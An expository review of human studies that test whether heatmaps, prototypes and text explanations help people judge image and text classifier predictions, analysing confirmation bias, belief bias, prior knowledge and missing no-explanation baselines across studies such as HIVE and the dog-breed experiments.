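# Confirmation bias and prior knowledge in human studies of AI explanations

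## What can go wrong when people are asked to judge an AI explanation

An image classifier is a program that takes in a photograph and outputs the name of a class, such as a species of bird. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's millions of internal numbers why it labeled one photograph a sparrow and another a finch. Researchers have therefore developed methods that generate an explanation, which here means anything a person sees that is meant to account for the model's output. To find out whether an explanation helps people, researchers recruit participants, show them explanations and set them a task.

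Human studies of AI explanations go wrong in two main ways. People tend to accept a prediction they are shown, regardless of the explanation that comes with it. They also often know enough about the subject, such as birds or films, to do the task without the explanation. In both cases, participants can score fairly well for reasons that have little to do with the explanation.

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a small brown bird with a streaked breast "song sparrow" (the predicted label), but the dataset lists it as a Lincoln's sparrow (the true label). The model is wrong, but a person would need a fair amount of birdwatching experience to notice.

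An explanation for this output could be a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the photograph said to matter for the output, such as the breast. When the input is text, a heatmap highlights words. The explanation could also be a prototype, a piece of a training photograph that the model compares with the new one, perhaps the breast of another song sparrow. Or it could be a text, such as "streaked breast, long rounded tail". Some explanations are more complicated. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested several models on bird photographs, including ProtoPNet, which backs a single prediction with ten prototypes, their source images, heatmaps, similarity scores and weights. The researchers removed most of this before showing the explanations to participants. Any of these explanations might look much the same if the bird really were a song sparrow, so they may not help people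 tell whether the output is correct.

### What participants have to do

Researchers usually put one of three questions to participants.

In one task, participants see the photograph, the prediction and its explanation, and are asked whether the prediction is right. They answer yes or no, or give a degree of confidence. Kim and colleagues use a version of this question.

The participant sees several predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and picks the one they think is right. For the sparrow, the explanations might be heatmaps for "song sparrow," "Lincoln's sparrow" and two other species.

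In forward simulation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017, participants predict what the model will output, even when that output is wrong. A participant who recognises a Lincoln's sparrow must still answer "song sparrow" if that is what the model outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. They value this property because it indicates that the person understands why the model produces its outputs. But there are easier ways to predict the outputs than by understanding the model, and a correct prediction made in one of those ways does not indicate understanding.

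### Accepting the answer on offer

The yes-or-no question encourages confirmation bias, which Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, defines as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways "partial to existing beliefs, expectations, or a hypothesis in hand". In a bird study, a predicted label such as "song sparrow" gives participants such a hypothesis. Few of them care whether the bird is a song sparrow, but Nickerson stresses that people treat evidence one-sidedly even when they have no stake in the answer.

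In a classic demonstration of confirmation bias, Wason (1960, *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule. To find the rule, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons, and were told whether each set obeyed it. They were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six students announced it at the first attempt, 22 first announced a wrong rule, and one never announced any. A student who suspects "numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 gets a yes, and will get a yes for every other set that fits this guess, because all such sets are in increasing order. The students who were right at the first attempt had tried eight sets on average, compared with fewer than four for those who were wrong.

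According to Nickerson, Wetherick objected in 1962 that a test set does not show what the person who chose it had in mind. Someone who tries 3, 5, 7 may want to support "going up by two" or to rule out "even numbers". Wason had collected written reasons, which partly answers the objection. The same objection applies to studies of AI explanations, because an answer on a questionnaire rarely shows how the participant arrived at it.

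The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the heatmap highlights the breast in 80% of the cases where "song sparrow" is right and also in 80% of the cases where it is wrong. The ratio is 1, so the heatmap doesn't help people judge whether the prediction is right. If it highlighted the breast in only 40% of the wrong cases, the ratio would be 2, and even odds that the prediction is right would become odds of two to one. Nickerson cites a series of studies in which people attend to the first probability and neglect the second. A participant who does this asks whether the breast is a sensible place to look for a song sparrow, decides that it is, and answers yes.

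Researchers who study AI explanations often use the term "confirmation bias" more loosely. Kim and colleagues use it when participants tend to believe predictions that come with explanations. This describes participants' answers, which more than one process could produce. One is acquiescence, a tendency to answer yes whatever the question. A researcher could distinguish acquiescence from confirmation bias by reversing the question. Asked "Is this prediction wrong?", someone who acquiesces will still say yes, while someone who has read the heatmap as support for "song sparrow" will say no. Participants may also have good reason to think that the model is right nine times in ten. Without further evidence, their best answer is then that any given prediction is correct, and it would be unfair to call that a bias.

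### Judging by what one already believes

Prior knowledge is what a participant knows about the subject before seeing the explanation. A birdwatcher can pick "Lincoln's sparrow" from a list without looking at the heatmaps, so Kim and colleagues leave the class names out of their multiple-choice question.

Knowledge can also distort how people weigh reasons. Psychologists use the term belief bias for judging a conclusion by how believable it is instead of by the reasons given for it. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, illustrate it with two arguments taken from Anderson and Hartzler. The first is "All birds are animals; no animals can fly; therefore no birds can fly." The second is the same, but with cats in place of birds. Both are valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, yet people reject the argument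 about birds more often. González and colleagues attribute this to a less believable premise, but both arguments share the false premise that no animals can fly, and only the argument about birds has a false conclusion.

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, measured the effect with arguments embedded in short prose passages. They asked students to assume that everything in each passage was true and to say whether the conclusion followed logically. One argument had the premises "no addictive things are inexpensive" and "some cigarettes are inexpensive", and the conclusion "some addictive things are not cigarettes". The conclusion does not follow from the premises, but it is obviously true, and people accept it. The table gives the percentage of students who said that the conclusion followed.

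| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 (64 students) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 (32 students) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

In Evans and colleagues' first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions at the same rate whether or not the argument supported them. For the third experiment, the researchers rewrote the instructions to stress that a conclusion counted only if it followed from the passage alone, but participants still accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions two thirds of the time. One explanation they offer is that people accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree.

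Something similar could easily happen when people judge an AI explanation. The predicted label is like the conclusion, and the heatmap or text is like the premises. If "song sparrow" looks right, a participant has little reason to ask whether the heatmap supports it. This is only an analogy, since a heatmap is hardly a premise and a photograph has no logical form. But González and colleagues give two reasons to expect the bias in studies of AI explanations. First, time pressure makes people rely more on prior belief, and many of these studies recruit online workers who earn more per hour the faster they finish. Second, neutral material has the same effect, and language model researchers tend to use it, such as passages from Wikipedia.

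The form of the question matters too. In the first two experiments of *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014), participants saw two syllogisms side by side, judged which was valid, and showed no belief bias. When they could see only one set of premises at a time, believability did affect their judgments, and they were more accurate on unbelievable conclusions. This gives some support for asking "which of these is right?" instead of "is this right?", though people may need to see the alternatives together.

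González and colleagues extend the term "belief bias" to a simpler effect, in which forward simulation gets easier when the model's predictions match what people already expect. Prior knowledge alone can produce this effect, without the participant misjudging any reasons.

Forward simulation is also vulnerable to label leakage, in which the explanation gives away the answer that the participant is supposed to work out. An explanation such as "the streaked breast is typical of a song sparrow" leaves the participant nothing to predict. Less obvious cases occur in practice. LIME, which approximates a model around one input with a simple weighted sum, supplies a predicted probability along with the weights, and Hase and Bansal point out that this nearly reveals the output. In reading comprehension, where the model's answer is a stretch of words from a passage, a heatmap can highlight the answer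 itself.

### What a participant scores by ignoring the explanation

How much damage can all this do? For several strategies that make no use of the explanation, the score follows from simple arithmetic.

In forward simulation, participants predict a model's output. If the model identifies birds correctly 90% of the time, a participant who knows the birds can match its output 90% of the time by always naming the true label, without learning anything about the model. A score of 85% among participants with heatmaps therefore wouldn't show that the heatmaps helped, since a good birdwatcher would score higher without one.

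Less expert participants gain less from prior knowledge. Suppose there are two classes, the participant names the true label with probability *k*, and the model is right with probability *a*. The participant and the model agree when both are right or both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer. If their mistakes are independent, the participant scores *ka* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *a*), which is 74% when *k* is 80% and *a* is 90%.

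In a design known as balanced errors, the model is right on half of the test items and wrong on the other half. Then *a* is 50%, and the formula gives 50% whatever the value of *k*. With two classes, the expert who always names the true label therefore does no better than someone guessing at random. The design gives less protection when there are more classes. With four, naming the true label still scores 50% but random guessing scores 25%, so the bird expert keeps a 25-point advantage.

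Even with two classes, the 50% figure assumes that people and models make mistakes independently, which is doubtful because they may well find the same photographs hard. Suppose the model is right on half the items, and participants name the true label on 90% of those but on only 60% of the rest. They then match the model on 90% of the first half and 40% of the second, which averages 65%, again without seeing any explanation.

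On the yes-or-no question, a participant who always answers yes scores 100% on correct predictions and 0% on wrong ones. Their overall score equals the share of predictions that are correct, which is 90% if the researchers took a representative sample from the model above and 50% if they balanced the errors. Someone who answers yes 70% of the time at random scores 70% on correct predictions and 30% on wrong ones. The two scores add up to 100% for anyone who answers without regard to whether the prediction is right. The amount by which the sum exceeds 100% measures how well a participant can tell right predictions from wrong ones. Readers can't judge this ability from a study that reports only how often participants agreed with correct predictions.

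On a multiple-choice question with four options and one correct answer, blind guessing scores 25% on average. But a participant who immediately sees that the bird is not a gull or a pelican can rule out two of the four species and score 50% on average by guessing between the other two.

These calculations cannot replace measurement, because real participants mix strategies and pick up unintended hints. A study also needs a no-explanation baseline, the score of participants who do the same task without the explanation. Hase and Bansal, who write that no earlier simulation study had included such a comparison, balanced their errors on two-class tasks, for which the arithmetic above suggests a score of about 50%. Before seeing any explanation, their participants predicted the model's output correctly in 69.71% of forward-simulation answers. They had first studied 16 examples of its predictions,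 which may have helped. If the study had reported only a score of 70% with explanations, a reader who compared it with 50% would have credited the explanations with 20 points that participants could get without them.

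## Dog-breed studies that showed the model's label

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether people can use heatmaps to spot a faulty classifier. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom reported some experience with machine learning. Each participant played a quality tester at a start-up that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's labels and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready to be sold. They then picked one of four listed reasons for their rating or wrote their own.

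The classifier had to tell apart ten breeds, including pugs, Chihuahuas and Saint Bernards. The researchers chose breeds they knew themselves and gave participants a short guide to them. There were five conditions:

- a normal model
- a model with random numbers in its last layer
- a model trained on photographs with randomised breed names
- a model trained on photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as snow for Great Pyrenees
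- the normal model applied to breeds that were not among its ten

The fourth model has learned a spurious correlation between snow and the Great Pyrenees, so it can get the right answer by recognising snow. The correlation holds in the training data but has nothing to do with what makes a dog a Great Pyrenees.

The heatmaps came from three methods: Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. All three start by calculating how strongly the model's output responds to small changes in each pixel. The table gives median ratings, with means in brackets where the researchers report them.

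| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 (3.88) | 4 (3.77) | 3 (2.81) |
| Background fault | 2 (2.35) | 2 (1.98) | 3 (3.05) |
| Randomised breed names | 1 | 2 (1.31) | 1 (1.94) |

At least one figure in the last row must be wrong. SmoothGrad can't have both a median of 2 and a mean of 1.31, because on a scale that starts at 1, a median of 2 implies a mean of about 1.5 or more. Perhaps someone swapped two of the medians. The ratings for the other two conditions appear only in a box plot, but the researchers write that participants firmly rejected the model with the random last layer and did not recommend the model when it labeled unfamiliar breeds.

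Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants relied mainly on the labels. Participants' stated reasons support this for three of the four faults. With randomised breed names, participants overwhelmingly cited the model's predictions. They also cited wrong labels for the random last layer and the unfamiliar breeds, and rarely mentioned the heatmaps.

In the other two conditions, the heatmaps did affect people's judgments. Participants rated the same normal model about a point lower when its heatmaps came from Integrated Gradients, which the labels seem unlikely to explain. For the background fault, most participants said that the heatmap did not highlight the part of the image they expected. The mean rating was 1.5 points lower than for the normal model with Gradient and 1.8 points lower with SmoothGrad, but slightly higher with Integrated Gradients, so that method didn't help participants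 tell the good model from the bad one.

Even a sensible-looking heatmap is weak grounds for approving a model. For the normal model, 30% of participants shown Gradient heatmaps and 40% of those shown SmoothGrad heatmaps said the heatmap highlighted what they expected. *AttributionLab* (2023) explains that a network may use different features from the ones people use, so trusting a heatmap because it marks the obvious object is confirmation bias.

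### What a wrong label gives away

A model trained on randomised breed names should be right about one time in ten, so a participant looking at four photographs would see 3.6 wrong labels on average. On breeds the model wasn't trained on, every label is wrong because the model can't give the right name. Participants who can recognise a breed such as the Chihuahua will reject such a model because of its labels, without looking at a heatmap.

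The study had no group that saw labels without heatmaps, so we can't tell whether the heatmaps lowered these ratings, or by how much. The ratings are also weak evidence against heatmaps. A participant who has just seen a pug labeled "Newfoundland" has no reason to study the heatmap, so the rating doesn't show what they would have thought of it.

The heatmaps may have differed too little for people to notice much. In a separate test on a classifier of birds and dogs, Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps for correctly labeled training images with those for the same images after mislabeling. On a similarity measure where 1 means identical, the scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.99.

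Participants doubted the model with the background fault, even though its labels are right as long as each dog appears in front of its usual background. However, they rejected it less firmly than the other faulty models, and some still recommended it. The heatmaps may have caused the doubt, but a Saint Bernard pasted in front of a waterfall might look suspicious anyway. A no-explanation baseline would have helped here too.

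Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people may have relied on labels because the task was about dog breeds, and that it is unclear how people would respond to a subject they know nothing about.

### Accepting or rejecting one label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) did include a baseline in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. They asked 320 online participants whether a displayed label was right. Of these, 161 saw photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, about half of them man-made objects. The other 159 saw photographs of 120 dog breeds.

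Everyone saw the photograph, the predicted label and the model's confidence in it. One group got nothing more. Two groups also got heatmaps, one from GradCAM and the other from Extremal Perturbation, both methods for explaining a classifier. A fourth group got a heatmap from a program that marks the most eye-catching object and ignores the classifier. The last group got the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class. Each group had 30 to 35 people per dataset.

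Before each question, participants read a definition of the predicted class and saw three sample photographs of it, which should have reduced the advantage of people who already knew the class. They answered 40 yes-or-no questions. Ten of these were easy attention checks, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed too many of them.

For the ordinary photographs, each dataset had 150 correct and 150 incorrect predictions. The table gives the percentage of correct labels that participants accepted and the percentage of wrong labels that they rejected. The surplus is the sum of these two percentages minus 100.

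| Shown in addition to label and confidence | ImageNet: right accepted | ImageNet: wrong rejected | ImageNet: surplus | Dogs: right accepted | Dogs: wrong rejected | Dogs: surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.62 | 60.80 | 46.42 | 75.14 | 41.71 | 16.85 |
| GradCAM | 89.14 | 59.38 | 48.52 | 77.85 | 39.47 | 17.32 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.67 | 60.31 | 46.98 | 79.03 | 32.48 | 11.51 |
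| Eye-catching object | 83.77 | 60.42 | 44.19 | 71.17 | 46.18 | 17.35 |
| Similar photographs | 89.28 | 63.33 | 52.61 | 79.56 | 33.01 | 12.57 |

Changing the explanation moved the surplus by at most about six points from the baseline, while switching from ImageNet to dogs lowered it by 27 to 40 points, depending on the group. GradCAM users accepted more of the correct labels than the baseline group did, but also more of the wrong ones. The extra wrong acceptances offset most of the gain on dogs and less than half of it on ImageNet.

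For dog images, every group accepted more than half of the wrong labels. Participants who saw only the label and confidence accepted 67% of all labels, and those who saw Extremal Perturbation heatmaps or similar photographs accepted 73%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that heatmaps covering a dog's face are persuasive even when the breed is wrong, and that three photographs of malamutes look like good evidence to someone who can't tell a malamute from an Eskimo dog. The heatmaps of eye-catching objects, which contained no information about the classifier, led participants to reject the most wrong dog labels, apparently because the heatmaps looked poor.

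The researchers also included 150 images per dataset that they had altered slightly to make the classifier get them wrong. With these images, the groups scored between 57% and 62% on dogs. Two thirds of the predictions were now wrong, so a participant who rejected every prediction would have scored about 67%.

A different mix of images reverses the ranking. Nguyen and colleagues estimated how each group would score if correct and incorrect predictions were as common as they are in the original datasets. On dogs, the group shown similar photographs then comes first with 82.88%, just ahead of the 81.14% for a rule that accepts any label with a confidence of at least 50%. On the balanced images, the same group scored only 56.73%, less than the people who got no explanation. The group accepted too many labels, but this lowers its score little on the natural mix, where the model is usually right.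 The model labels about 71% of dog photographs correctly and with high confidence, and the group accepted 97% of those.

### What knowing the category changes

When a photograph shows a familiar object, the yes-or-no question tests whether participants can recognise it. They see a teapot and check whether the label says "teapot", so the explanation can add little. Participants who don't know a dog breed have to judge whether the label is plausible from the photograph, the confidence score and the explanation. The explanation can then influence their answer more, but the researchers may be measuring how persuasive it is.

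This also explains how two dog-breed studies could get such different results. Adebayo and colleagues used ten breeds, many of which look nothing like each other, so wrong labels stood out. Nguyen and colleagues used 120 breeds, many of which look almost the same as another breed. They also removed 71 photographs of dogs that the model had labeled as something other than a dog, because participants could often reject those labels instantly. Adebayo and colleagues' randomised labels had the same problem to a lesser degree.

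Participants also told Nguyen and colleagues whether they already knew each category, and they did in 79% of ImageNet trials and 43% of dog trials. Within each dataset, prior knowledge made surprisingly little difference to accuracy. On ImageNet, people were between 0.5 and 6.4 points more accurate on categories they knew, depending on the group. On dogs, two groups were less than half a point more accurate on breeds they knew, and the other three were slightly less accurate on them.

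I would not use these self-reports to rule out prior knowledge as a factor. Someone who says they know what a malamute is may still be unable to distinguish it from an Eskimo dog, and the sample photographs gave everyone some help. I would not use the comparison between datasets to measure the effect of prior knowledge either, since the dog task may be harder only because the breeds look alike.

The researchers repeated the ImageNet task with 11 machine learning experts. The six who saw similar photographs averaged 76.67%, and the five who saw GradCAM averaged 68.00%. The sample was very small and had no baseline group, and expertise in machine learning doesn't make people better at recognising birds.

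### Knowing which fault to look for

In the background condition, testers need knowledge of how classifiers fail more than knowledge of dogs. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of prior knowledge directly in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models to associate one class with a spurious signal, which was a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to images of other classes changed the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time.

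In the user study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, again from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that the model might rely on spurious signals, and did not tell the other. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, scores from a method called TCAV, a ranking of the most influential training images, or only the predictions. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user names, so a tester has to think of stripes before testing for them. These are the median ratings:

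| Explanation | Not told: sound model | Not told: faulty model | Told: sound model | Told: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The bottom row shows the baseline that was missing in 2020. People who saw only predictions and had no warning gave the faulty model a 4, the same as the sound one, so this time the fault did go unnoticed.

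Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who didn't know about the fault, and that only TCAV worked for those who did. This is right if "worked" means that participants rejected the faulty model. But uninformed participants with any of the three explanations rated the faulty model a point lower than the baseline group did, and those with SmoothGrad or TCAV also rated it below the sound model. Among participants with TCAV, those who were told about the fault rated both models a point lower than those who weren't. So the warning may have made people more suspicious in general without making them better at telling the models apart, although medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

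Knowing what to look for can also mislead testers. The researchers took SmoothGrad heatmaps of dog photographs with the tag and measured how similar they were to a map that marks only the tag. The similarity was 0.76 for models that relied on the tag and 0.73 for models that did not. A tester who suspects the tag and sees it highlighted has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the model uses it.

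Other researchers dispute the broader claim. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score how well explanation methods detect spurious signals that the user doesn't know about, and argues that some of these methods may be effective. A good score would mean that the explanation contains the necessary information, whereas the user study examined whether testers would notice it.

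### The case for showing labels

The best argument for showing the label is that real users see it. A quality tester sees the model's prediction along with the heatmap, and a company deciding whether to add heatmaps to its product wants to know whether they help people who already have the label. If wrong labels alone are enough to expose a bad model, the heatmaps add nothing in that situation.

Answering this question requires a no-explanation baseline and separate results for right and wrong predictions. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps for images, including the three above, and found that 21 had no such baseline. Of the 47 that did, 55% reported some benefit, 30% some harm and 70% some result with no effect (a study could report more than one). When participants had to classify the image, the benefits were usually limited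 to cases where the AI was right. GradCAM followed this pattern in Nguyen and colleagues' study. The same pattern would appear if heatmaps merely made people agree with the AI more often.

Researchers still use trust ratings. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated heatmaps for images of clothing and everyday objects on statements including "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." Most people can recognise a shoe or a cat without help, so a high rating could reflect the heatmap, the participant's own view of the image, or both.

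Showing the label is less suitable for measuring how much information an explanation contains. To measure that, researchers have to remove easier ways to get the answer. Kim and colleagues compared results with and without the true labels to see how much this matters.

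## Asking participants to confirm one prediction: the HIVE agreement task

In both dog-breed studies, participants who knew the breeds could check the label against the photograph. Kim and colleagues at Princeton University made this much harder in *HIVE* by hiding the class names. In their agreement task, participants see a photograph, a prediction such as "Species 90" and an explanation. They then say whether they are fairly or somewhat confident that the prediction is correct, or fairly or somewhat confident that it is incorrect.

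*HIVE* includes 19 studies, 11 of which use this task. Each study had 50 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They lived in the US and had completed more than 1,000 jobs, with an approval rate of at least 98%. On average, they knew a little about machine learning, but less than the basics.

Each participant judged ten predictions, five right and five wrong, in random order. The researchers first explained the method in plain language, with one correct and one incorrect prediction as examples. After the task, participants saw their results and learned that half of the predictions had been wrong.

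### The four methods

The studies used photographs from ImageNet and a dataset of 200 bird species. They tested two methods that produce heatmaps and two that use prototypes.

GradCAM marks the regions of the photograph that contributed to a trained classifier's score for a given class. It can do this for any class, including ones the classifier did not predict.

BagNet is itself a classifier. It calculates the evidence for each class in each small patch of the photograph separately, then adds up the evidence across patches and picks the class with the highest total. The heatmap displays the evidence for one class, so it shows part of the actual calculation.

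ProtoPNet finds the regions of the photograph that most resemble its prototypes, scores each resemblance and picks the class with the highest weighted sum of scores. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. At each step, it checks whether one prototype is present in the photograph, and the result determines which prototype it checks for next, until it reaches a species. With both methods, participants rated how similar each prototype was to the matching region, which made them look at the whole explanation before judging the prediction.

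### How many wrong predictions participants accepted

The table counts both "confident" and "somewhat confident that the prediction is correct" as acceptance. Some of the GradCAM and BagNet studies also showed participants three example photographs from the predicted class. Most of the percentages come from the *Supplementary material for "HIVE"*. The last two columns are rough values calculated from the percentages, as explained below, and do not come from Kim and colleagues.

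| Photographs and explanation | Correct accepted (%) | Wrong accepted (%) | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 0.15 | −0.52 |
| Birds, GradCAM with examples | 83.2 | 63.2 | 0.62 | −0.65 |
| Birds, BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 0.50 | −0.44 |
| Birds, BagNet with examples | 83.6 | 55.6 | 0.84 | −0.56 |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 0.53 | −0.35 |
| ImageNet, GradCAM | 70.8 | 55.2 | 0.42 | −0.34 |
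| ImageNet, GradCAM with examples | 78.4 | 56.4 | 0.62 | −0.47 |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 66.0 | 64.4 | 0.04 | −0.39 |
| ImageNet, BagNet with examples | 77.2 | 57.2 | 0.56 | −0.46 |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions in every row, and about 60% on average. With ProtoTree, they judged 53.6% of all predictions correctly, which is not significantly better than chance. They did no better in a version where they marked the first step they disagreed with in the tree. Participants scored 86.5% on a practice tree that sorted fruit, so decision trees themselves don't seem to have been the problem.

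Hiding the class names in HIVE seems to have removed much of the advantage of familiar subjects. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, which showed the names, people were far better at judging labels for ordinary objects than for dog breeds. In HIVE, participants who saw GradCAM explanations did better on ImageNet than on birds, but those who saw BagNet explanations did worse on ImageNet.

### Separating discrimination from readiness to say yes

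These percentages depend on both how different right and wrong predictions look to participants and how convincing a prediction has to look before they accept it. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, measures the two separately.

Suppose a number can represent how right each prediction, shown with its explanation, looks to a participant. The numbers for wrong and correct predictions form two bell curves of the same width, usually with a higher average for correct predictions. The participant accepts every prediction whose number is above a fixed cutoff.

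Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. If it is zero, the participant cannot tell right predictions from wrong ones. The criterion is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the two centres. A negative criterion means the participant leans towards answering yes.

To calculate both, let *z*(*p*) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the curve below it, so that *z*(0.5) is 0. Let *H* be the share of correct predictions that participants accept and *F* the share of wrong ones. Then

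- sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- criterion = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

For GradCAM on birds, *z*(0.724) is 0.595 and *z*(0.672) is 0.445, so the sensitivity is 0.15 and the criterion is −0.52. For ProtoPNet, the two *z*-values are 0.619 and 0.090, so the sensitivity is 0.53 and the criterion is −0.35.

Both sensitivities are low. Someone with no leaning would judge 53% of predictions correctly at a sensitivity of 0.15 and 60% at 0.53. The headline figure of 60% therefore overstates the leaning. Even without any leaning, ProtoPNet users would have accepted about 40% of the wrong predictions, and GradCAM users about 47%, because both groups could hardly tell wrong predictions from right ones. The lenient cutoff accounts for the remaining 14 points for ProtoPNet and 20 for GradCAM.

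These values are rough because they pool 50 people who differed a lot, with a standard deviation between participants of more than 20 points for both GradCAM percentages on birds. Pooling people with different cutoffs usually makes sensitivity look lower than it is for a typical person. But sensitivity can't be calculated separately for each person, because each saw only five right and five wrong predictions. Many would score 0% or 100% on one kind, and *z* is infinite at both values. The GradCAM percentages also have standard errors of about three points each, so the true sensitivity could easily be zero rather than 0.15. The leaning towards yes is much too large to be explained by sampling error.

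### What the example photographs did

Kim and colleagues added the example photographs because ProtoPNet and ProtoTree already show people whole photographs from the predicted class, as the sources of their prototypes. The examples increased accuracy by 5.3 percentage points for GradCAM and 7.1 for BagNet. They raised sensitivity and moved the criterion further towards yes in all four comparisons.

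On birds, without examples, sensitivity is 0.53 for ProtoPNet and 0.15 for GradCAM. With examples, GradCAM reaches 0.62. ProtoPNet's advantage may therefore have come from the photographs of other birds, which let participants judge whether the birds looked like the same species, rather than from how it explains its prediction. Participants can make that comparison without knowing any bird names. An expert could also identify the species from the source photographs, so hiding the names does not fully remove prior knowledge.

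### The missing baseline

None of this shows whether the explanations made people say yes, because Kim and colleagues have no group without explanations. They compare accuracy with chance instead, which is a natural choice because the names are hidden. A participant without an explanation would see only a bird and the words "Species 90", and would have to guess.

But guessing determines only the accuracy, which averages 50% however often people say yes. A group without explanations would have had a sensitivity of zero, but its criterion is unknown. If that group had also accepted 60% of the predictions, the explanations would be unlikely to have caused the tendency to say yes. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, people who saw only the label and the model's confidence accepted 58% of the wrong dog labels.

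The studies with example photographs could easily have included a baseline group that saw the photograph and the three examples without a heatmap. Comparing this group with the others would have shown how the heatmap affected both participants' sensitivity and their readiness to say yes.

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, did include groups without explanations. Their 136 online participants read short passages, each with a question and an answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. Each participant judged eight answers, four of which were wrong. The researchers told participants that an AI had produced all the answers and explanations, although people had written some of them.

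The study had nine groups of 15 or 16 people. Four groups saw highlighted words in the passage, and three saw a written explanation. Two groups saw no explanation, one for each set of questions. The table shows how often each group judged the answers correctly.

| Highlighted passages | Accuracy (%) | Written explanations | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 80.8 | People's explanations | 76.7 |
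| **No explanation** | **79.2** | **No explanation** | **72.5** |
| Conservative LRP | 72.5 | ChatGPT | 67.5 |
| People's highlights | 71.9 | Sentences from the passage | 67.5 |
| Only the answer highlighted | 71.7 | | |

Conservative LRP, like Integrated Gradients, produces heatmaps. The groups without explanations were more accurate than five of the seven groups with them. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant (*p* = 0.28 for highlights and 0.33 for text), and Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that their study was too small to detect or rule out the small effects typical of this field. The results therefore don't show that explanations made people less accurate.

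The control groups are more informative about the tendency to say yes. All nine groups together accepted 95% of the correct answers and 48% of the wrong ones. The two control groups made 58 errors in 240 judgements. At most 29 of these errors were rejections of correct answers, because there were only 29 such rejections in the whole study. The control groups therefore accepted between 29 (24%) and 58 (48%) of their 120 wrong answers. If their errors were divided like everyone else's, the figure is about 43%. People can thus accept many wrong answers from an AI even without an explanation.

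This doesn't settle the question for *HIVE*. Pafla and colleagues' participants could find the right answer in the passage, but a *HIVE* participant without an explanation would have had no basis for judging the prediction.

### Is it confirmation bias?

In their 2021 preprint, Kim and colleagues called the tendency to accept predictions a "small but significant" confirmation bias because participants' average confidence in ProtoPNet and ProtoTree predictions was 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 4, with a midpoint of 2.5. For wrong ProtoPNet predictions, the average was 2.4, even though participants accepted slightly more than half of them. The people who rejected these predictions must have been more confident than those who accepted them.

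Confirmation bias in Nickerson's sense would mean that participants read the same evidence more favourably because the model had already proposed an answer. Consistent with this, ProtoPNet users gave the prototypes an average similarity of 2.9 out of 4 when they accepted the prediction and 2.0 when they rejected it. But they may have accepted the prediction because the prototypes looked similar, as the researchers intended. The researchers could have distinguished between these explanations by asking other people to rate the same pairs without knowing which species the model had chosen. Another test is to compare the model's prediction with an answer the participant gave beforehand.

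Participants chose between two "correct" options and two "incorrect" ones, so acquiescence is a less likely explanation than it would be for a yes-or-no question. However, the "correct" options came first in the ProtoPNet interface, and some people may favour the top of a list. Reversing the order would have tested this. Several participants were surprised by their low scores, which suggests they had tried to judge the predictions rather than just clicking through.

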